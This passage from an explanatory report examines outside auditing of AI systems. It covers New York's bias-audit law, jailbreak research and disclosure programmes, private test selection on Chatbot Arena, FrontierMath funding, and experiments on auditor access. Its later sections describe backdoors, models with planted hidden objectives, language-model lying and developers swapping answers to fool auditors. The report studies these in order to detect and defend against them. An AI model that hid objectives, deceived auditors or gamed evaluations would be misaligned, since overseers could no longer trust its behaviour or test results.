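The study cannot show that the 95% of employers for which the researchers found no audit report were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use this kind of tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. It might be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report somewhere obscure, or commissioned an audit, disliked the result and withheld it. Employers with no posted notice might also have sent it by email or post, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance",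 in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Dye identified this problem in voluntary disclosure, where a firm with bad news can hide among firms that have no news to report. The law was meant to solve it by making disclosure compulsory, but employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so there are still many innocent reasons why an employer might disclose nothing.

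An employer with a bad result also has a good reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff, and no federal safe harbour protects an employer that publishes one to comply with the city's rule. An employer worried about a lawsuit may find it safest to give the score slightly less weight and declare itself exempt.

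### What the published audits contain

Employers publish some unflattering audit results, which weakens the case that they widely hide bad ones. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in their reports were above 0.8. Results would look this good if employers withheld bad ones, and the study suggested that employers' discretion might be the reason. In a much larger sample of 116 audits from 44 reports, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a report contains many ratios. The earlier study covered 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports, so the other 4% amounts to about 15 low ratios, or more than one per report on average.

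Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race or sex, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

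We calculate the lower limit by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit by assuming that it selected them all. In the city's made-up example, which has 250 unknown applicants, the selection rate for Black men could be anywhere from 95/476 (20%) to 345/476 (72%). Dividing by the white men's rate gives an impact ratio between 0.38 and 1.39, so we can learn very little from the published ratio of 0.81.

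Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. If they did, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants are distributed like the known ones, the share falls to 28%. Even 28% is a lot of uncertainty for audits that employers present as reassurance.

Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

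Pooling also makes it hard for a job seeker to tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools by DCI Consulting Group, and these audits appear to include results from the same analyses. The rules permit this.

Still, the law has given outsiders figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups, which they almost entirely lacked before. It allowed Gerchick and colleagues to compile a public dataset of results for the tools of 22 vendors, audited by 11 firms. They could spot the random scores and the duplicated results only because the law had made employers publish their methods along with their ratios. It also created a market for auditors. It is unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think researchers cannot find out while so many employers publish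 nothing. Gerchick and colleagues propose some simple fixes, such as a central public register and a ban on overwriting old audits, which several employers or auditors had done.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported that the city's enforcement of the rule between July 2023 and June 2025 had been "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These cases concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results.

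These were potential violations, and 17 of them does not mean 17 guilty companies. The sample also has an important limit. As Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. So the comparison shows that the city checked published audits poorly, but neither count covers the employers that published nothing. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which carried out a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the Comptroller's staff may well have been reviewing some of their firm's own work.)

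The department mostly waited for complaints, and its complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that seldom looks for violations and loses most of the complaints would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling, closer review of audits, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or commit to fully investigating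 the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. In October the department proposed a rule that companies cannot escape liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as one of the laws the department can use against harmful algorithms, but the large cases it describes concern delivery workers' pay. The city council has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, in the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). The new division has the skills to recheck every bias audit published so far. But the department would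 have to demand employers' records, without waiting for a complaint, to find those that failed to publish a required audit.

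## Testing from outside with public access only

The students who searched for New York's bias audits could see only what employers had posted. Researchers who study chatbots can open an account for a few dollars and test the product themselves, which is how academics, journalists and civil society groups mostly work. But the vendor sets the terms of the account and can close it if it dislikes the test. Public leaderboards of AI models have a different weakness, which is that vendors badly want to rank high on them and the largest vendors have had more chances than others to do so.

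### Terms of service as a barrier

From outside, a researcher can find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon only by asking it, but the vendor's terms of service usually forbid this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research on "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A vendor can respond to a breach by suing the researcher or closing their account, which they may need for all their other work on that model.

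"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", written mostly by academics who do this kind of testing, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common or how justified the suspensions were. The case it does describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon came to hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Its terms included a warning to anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect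 that money from You".

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorisation, which arguably describes a jailbreak. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets around a technical measure that protects copyrighted work. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who only types prompts. But companies have already used such laws against security researchers, and when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

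In 2022 the US Justice Department promised not to bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for "good faith" security research, according to a CyberScoop article on AI testing. The promise doesn't stop companies from suing, and a test of whether a chatbot produces racist answers may not count as security research.

These risks affect what researchers choose to test. In informal conversations, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they sometimes picked milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or shared their results only with close contacts. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's, which were capable, widely used and easy to connect to a researcher's own software. Many researchers hesitated to test OpenAI's models, although the company often enforced its rules laxly. Longpre and colleagues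 acknowledge that their sample was small and unrepresentative. It left out people whom the rules had deterred from testing at all, so the findings probably understate the problem.

### The safe-harbour proposals

In March 2024 researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing. It had more than 200 signatories at launch, according to ReadWrite, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* later put the number at over 350. Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments in an accompanying paper.

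The first is a legal safe harbour. The company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules, and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the research. In return, researchers avoid violating users' privacy or disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Some companies already had safe harbours, but mostly for traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered that right the most important thing to change, because researchers can't rely on the promise if the company embarrassed by their results decides whether it applies.

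The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan has vetted access to Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeal after it suspends an account. Neither safe harbour would protect a researcher from criminal law. In some places, for example, generating certain images is a crime even for a test.

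One objection is that looser rules would help the malicious users whom the terms of service are meant to deter, since a terrorist could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour depends on what people do, not on who they say they are. Someone who published a working attack, or used it to cause harm, would break the rules and lose the protection.

This reply is persuasive for the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards. It is weaker for the technical one, because the company has to decide whether to block the user as soon as a dangerous prompt arrives, and a researcher's prompt may be identical to a criminal's. Vetting researchers solves most of this problem, but it excludes people without a university or a non-profit to vouch for them. Still, the existing rules probably deter researchers more than criminals, because a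 researcher who works under their own name may lose access to the subject of their research, while a criminal loses little when the company closes a throwaway account.

A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, followed in 2025 and dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Its more than 30 authors included some who had found one in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. In a talk also titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw tend to keep it to themselves, email one company, or post it on social media before someone else does. He contrasted this with ordinary software, where Google alone had paid outside researchers $12 million in a year for reporting flaws.

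Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal's three parts. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report, with the details a company needs to reproduce the problem, and would follow rules of engagement borrowed from security research. Companies would offer the legal and technical safe harbours. A new "Disclosure Coordination Center" would pass each report to every affected vendor and track how each vendor responds. This matters because the same attack often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI may leave Google's users exposed.

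Some of the same people have since built a tool for reporting flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that researchers often did not know where to report a flaw, and that the groups that received reports rarely passed them on. Their tool requires six pieces of information, accepts up to 30 in all, and prepares a single report for many recipients. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, filing the same report with a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. But when they released the tool in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

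### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "academic research related to model safety" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne cites the 2025 proposal among the recommendations behind it. The safe harbour protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

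*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) gives the fullest account of what developers accept. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

| Developer | What outsiders can report | Conditions |
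|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks that yield help with biological weapons | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information and some other safety flaws | Public programme since March 2026; jailbreaks excluded |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
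| Anthropic | Cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid; researchers may publish once they agree the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Traditional security flaws, where a programme exists | Jailbreaks excluded |

OpenAI's public programme, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), has strict entry conditions. For example, an attack that hijacks someone's AI agent must work at least half the time. OpenAI has since opened its biological programme to rolling applications, which improves on short testing windows, but it has kept the non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's similar agreement requires researchers to get the company's consent before disclosing any flaw, even one it has already fixed.

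These agreements fit the incentives in the worked example at the start, where the vendor profited from a secret test and lost from a published one. A bounty with a non-disclosure agreement gives the vendor a secret test by outsiders. The vendor also grades the findings itself, often against criteria that the researcher cannot see. A delay of perhaps a few months before publication is justified, because criminals could use a powerful jailbreak before the vendor fixes it. That risk doesn't justify permanent silence, or stopping a researcher from warning another vendor whose model has the same flaw.

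Google has given a different reason for excluding jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It tells users to report bad answers with buttons inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe the method behind an attack or to learn whether anyone had read the report. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives an email address for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

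A company might ignore such a report because it is disorganised, but it may also have a legal motive. A record that the company knew of a danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence, just as a low impact ratio could help a rejected job applicant in New York.

Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a more open arrangement is possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it mainly to US government pressure over Fable 5's hacking abilities. Their reason is that Anthropic's programme covering weapons that could kill many more people is far more secretive. For most other models and harms, a researcher who probes for dangerous answers still breaks the terms of service and can't be sure that a safe harbour applies.

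### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, seems to avoid many of these problems. Visitors to the website type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often each would beat the other. On the usual scale, a model that leads by 22 points should win about 53% of the time. Cheating ought to be difficult because the public writes the prompts and doesn't know which models it is judging.

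Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that large vendors had an advantage because they could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores in private, and put only their preferred version on the public leaderboard. The researchers collected contests between models from the leaderboard's website between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories.

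Many of the authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. This gives them a motive to criticise the leaderboard, but it also explains how they could do the research. As a competitor, Cohere received some of Arena's data and could enter its own models as an experiment. An academic who only voted on the website would have found the research much harder.

The advantage from private testing would exist even if all of a vendor's versions were equally good. Each score contains some luck, because only a limited number of people vote. If the true score is *β* and luck has a standard deviation of *σ*, a vendor that tests *n* equal versions and publishes the best score can expect

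E(published score) = *β* + *c*ₙ*σ*,

where *c*ₙ is the average highest value among *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions it is about 1.5, and for 27 it is about 2.

| Versions tested | Average gain, in standard deviations | Gain if *σ* = 5 points | Gain if *σ* = 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
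| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten versions. Each published score is a real test result, and the distortion comes entirely from the scores the vendor leaves out.

The two values of *σ* come from the two sides of the dispute. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, without telling Arena, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, which implies a *σ* of about 11 if it is the usual 95% margin. Arena objected that the margins overlapped, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is correct, but a vendor that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

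Arena estimates that 50 private tests add about 11 points once a model has 3,000 votes. Under the formula, this implies a *σ* of about 5, which is plausible because luck averages out as votes accumulate. Arena also complained that the researchers' larger estimates came from a simulation in which they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. This seems fair, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, which would require quite different spreads. The effect of luck alone is probably between 10 and 22 points for a vendor with 27 versions.

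That part of the effect also fades as new votes come in. If a model keeps 2,000 votes from the private test and then gets 2,000 new ones, all weighted equally, about half of the lucky gain remains. Arena promised in 2025 that if a vendor had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

But a vendor's versions usually differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. If voters really prefer one version, fresh votes won't remove its advantage. Arena sees this as a benefit, because vendors learn which version people like and the public gets a better model. This would be a good answer if every vendor had the same number of tries. When they don't, the leaderboard compares one vendor's best attempt with another's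 only attempt, and Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that a weaker family of models can then outrank a stronger one. The software developer Simon Willison argued that by hiding the rejected scores, Arena also conceals how consistently a vendor builds good models.

Vendors can also tune a version to suit the voters. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that people could download.

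### Who gets the votes, and what Arena changed

Vendors also get data from Arena, because they receive the prompts when their models take part in a contest. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. At their peak, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

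Arena replied that open models had a 40.9% share and accused the researchers of leaving many of them out. Singh and colleagues had counted open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which had another 8.9%. Together the two groups had 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable policy for a website, but it still gives the leading vendors more data.

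The data would help a vendor prepare for the test. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site. The copy trained without Arena data beat a comparison model 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained mostly on Arena data beat it 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the copy trained mostly on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it. Arena pointed out that another AI model had judged the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't directly show what would happen with human voters. The results do suggest that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts and not much else.

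The two sides also disagreed about whether the private tests were a secret privilege. Arena said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any vendor could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It added that, if image models were included, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in future that every vendor could test multiple versions, so the earlier policy evidently could have been clearer.

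Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, do state this. They mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and provide for a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. But Arena did not adopt their most important recommendation, to publish every score. Vendors can still get an unreleased model's results in private and withdraw the model. They can't stop the test of a public model once it begins.

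### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A vendor can also influence an outside test by paying for it. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 main problems, owned them, and had access to nearly all of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement around the time the company announced a record score for its o3 model.

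Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and even then did not explain who owned the problems. But Epoch could have told its contributors that an AI company was paying.

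A developer with access to the solutions could train a model on them, and the model would then score well without being better at mathematics. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, told readers he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model".

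Epoch's main remedy was a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. The separate set is a substantial improvement, but OpenAI still owns those problems and can read the questions, so it could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch is free to test any company's models and publish the results. However, it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, which makes Epoch's work difficult for other outsiders to check.

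### What outsiders have found

Outsiders have found many flaws using ordinary accounts. Longpre and colleagues list research showing that safeguards failed when people wrote in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safeguards through retraining services that developers sold. Freedom to Tinker reported that at a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a commercial model. Carlini worked for Google DeepMind, so he was an outsider to some of the companies he tested but not an ordinary member of the public.

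Newer safeguards have not ended this. Research by one of the pair Barton-Cooper and Gleave found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. It combined simple techniques that were already public.

These successes all show that a safeguard can fail, which an outsider can prove with one example and no help from the vendor. Showing how often a failure happens to real users is much harder from outside, because it requires the vendor's logs. Testers who have an agreement with the developer can go further, and European law gives some researchers a right to data, but ordinary customers have neither. The cause of a result can also be unclear. Longpre and colleagues note that when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the researcher can't tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the prompt or the website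 cut off the answer. If an attack works in March and fails in April, the vendor may have fixed the flaw or simply replaced the model.

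## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A vendor's control over access matters only if the level of access affects what an auditor can find. If an ordinary account were enough to uncover most serious flaws, outsiders could buy one, and the main remaining obstacle would be the terms of service. Researchers have argued for several years about how much access auditors need, and a few have now tried to measure it.

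### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much. Their paper surveys testing techniques and reports no new experiments. Three coauthors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, so they had a professional interest in deeper access.

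Much of their argument depends on the difference between finding a failure and ruling one out. No number of harmless answers can prove that a safeguard never fails. If a model fails on a fraction *f* of prompts, the chance that *n* randomly chosen prompts all miss the failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 prompts is about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 harmless answers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day could still fail hundreds of times. The calculation also assumes that the tester's prompts resemble those of real users. Random prompts would almost certainly miss a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

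White-box access makes the search for failures less random. A tester who can see all of a model's calculations can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. The tester changes the input in whatever direction brings the model closer to failing, then repeats. A black-box tester can only estimate the gradient, by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. Gradients are harder to use on language models, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, but researchers have found ways around this. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

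Black-box testers can get some of the benefits of white-box access by working on open models first. Researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, whose gradients they could see, and then tried them on the closed models. This slightly weakens the case for white-box access, although the method presumably works only while open models resemble closed ones.

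A model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare many answers, but one with white-box access can also train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them. This would be better evidence than many neutral answers, unless the classifier was too simple to find the pattern.

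An auditor who can retrain a model can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, because retraining on a few harmful examples sometimes brings the ability back. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could not have traced the material to those datasets by questioning a chatbot.

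### Does an auditor need to know why?

Cathy O'Neil, whose firm examined HireVue's hiring assessments, was unimpressed and argued in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe, that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave the reasons to the engineers. She argued that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to look for fixable ones. She doesn't care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

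The hospital tests of Epic's sepsis model support her, since the testers needed only the model's scores and the patients' records.

But O'Neil's audits use more than black-box access in Casper and colleagues' sense. She says she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people, which she gets from companies or from regulators who insist on having it. An ordinary customer has no such records. Nobody has them for a model before its release, which is when a developer would want to learn whether it can help someone build a weapon.

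Cen and Alur take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and lets the auditor repeat queries easily. They also write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the developer passes on the system's real answers, and Cen later helped run an experiment on what happens when the developer doesn't.

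### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an auditor also needs information about the model and enough time to use it. They propose three levels of access and match them to a European code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely.

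| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, the power to switch off filters | Retraining on the auditor's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Full view of activations and gradients, direct inspection of the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | How the developer ran its internal tests, settings for the model's tools | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts |
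| Time | At least 20 working days | No more than AL1 | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Cases where the release depends on the result |

Even AL1, which counts as black-box access, gives an auditor far more access than a paying customer gets. Unlike the outside researchers in the previous section, an auditor who can switch off the filters can tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

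The word probabilities in AL2 greatly reduce the sampling a tester needs. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about a million attempts to see it 100 times and estimate its frequency to within roughly 10%. A tester with word probabilities can calculate the frequency directly by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the answer. But this works only for an answer the tester has already thought of.

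Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much risk. They are more tentative about AL3 because the evidence for it comes from open models. They found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed one. Time can also be a serious constraint. Evaluators have sometimes had about a week, which is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems but usually not to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

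The paper is less clear about whether one kind of access can make up for another. Charnock and colleagues write that the different kinds don't appear to be interchangeable, since a backdoor may be very hard to find without white-box access even if the auditor has the full training data. But they also suggest that access to word probabilities could partly offset a short deadline, because the auditor would need fewer samples. An experiment could show when one kind of access can replace another.

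### The search for a hidden objective

In an "auditing game", researchers plant a hidden objective in a model and ask auditors to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, summarise the result, auditors with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and examine all its internals.)

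The game resembles a real audit in that auditors have to work out what is wrong without a list of possible problems. It also has a known right answer, so it is clear who succeeded. But a contest between a few teams over one model is weak evidence, because one team may have been better or luckier than another.

Another limitation is that the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, while the others had neither, so the result can't show whether either would have been enough alone. This matters because a developer might let auditors search its training data on a supervised computer but never give them access to the weights.

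Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of deception detectors that found a smaller advantage. Detectors with access to a model's internals only weakly outperformed those without it.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

In their own experiments, Goyal and colleagues replace the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor is allowed to see and gives a verdict. This lets them compare many more combinations of resources than a contest between human teams could. They train the probe on examples with known answers, then test it on new ones.

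The researchers vary three resources: access, data and computing power. Access starts with the model's final output and extends inward through its hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has. Computing power is the size of the probe, which ranges from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers. For each combination, they train a new probe and record its score.

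*P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) is the best score the probe reaches with access *a*, *n* queries and computing power *c*. A level curve joins all the combinations that give the same *P*, as a contour line on a map joins places of the same height. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can get the same score with less access by sending more queries. Where it runs parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource doesn't help.

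The researchers tested the probe on three tasks. In the results below, the first row shows reductions in error, and the other two show increases in the area under the curve, the measure used for Epic's model.

| Task | Models tested | Gain from access | Gain from data | Gain from a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10, for all but the smallest probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
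| Spot a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | About 0.19 | Useful up to about 100 queries per model | Very little |
| Spot a lie | 4 language models | 0.13 from the last hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further one | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035, given 3,000 transcripts |

### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

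gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The auditor measures the gap between groups much as New York's bias audits compare selection rates, but subtracts one rate from the other instead of dividing. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 simple yes-or-no classifiers with widely varying gaps, including some trained with a reward for treating the groups differently. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from its answers to between 4 and 100 queries.

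Access to the hidden layers barely helped. This makes sense because the gap between the groups' yes rates depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see, and the difficulty is having too few of them. If an auditor counts yes answers, splits *n* queries equally between the groups, and each group gets a yes about half the time, the typical error in the gap is about 1/√*n*, or 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. A vendor that refused to show its code would therefore do little to obstruct such an audit if it allowed unlimited queries, but a strict query limit could ruin the audit.

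### Manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer may be dishonest. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns either the model's real answer or its answer to a different input. To make the substitution hard to detect, the researchers chose a similar input to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

With only the model's yes or no, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a false "no" looks exactly like a true one. The probe's average score rose by 0.08 when it had access to the model's raw score, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer, hardly at all with the middle one, and by 0.05 with the first. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the query the developer really used.

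This is the clearest evidence in the study that an auditor may need access to internals, and it undermines Cen and Alur's guarantee that black-box results will be faithful. But the simulated developer cheated rather carelessly, by passing on the model's real activations for the wrong input, and the probe detected the mismatch between those activations and the query. A more determined developer could try to invent activations that fit the query. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing one answer, and that detecting it would take a sophisticated probe and many samples, but they didn't test either claim.

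### Lies told by language models

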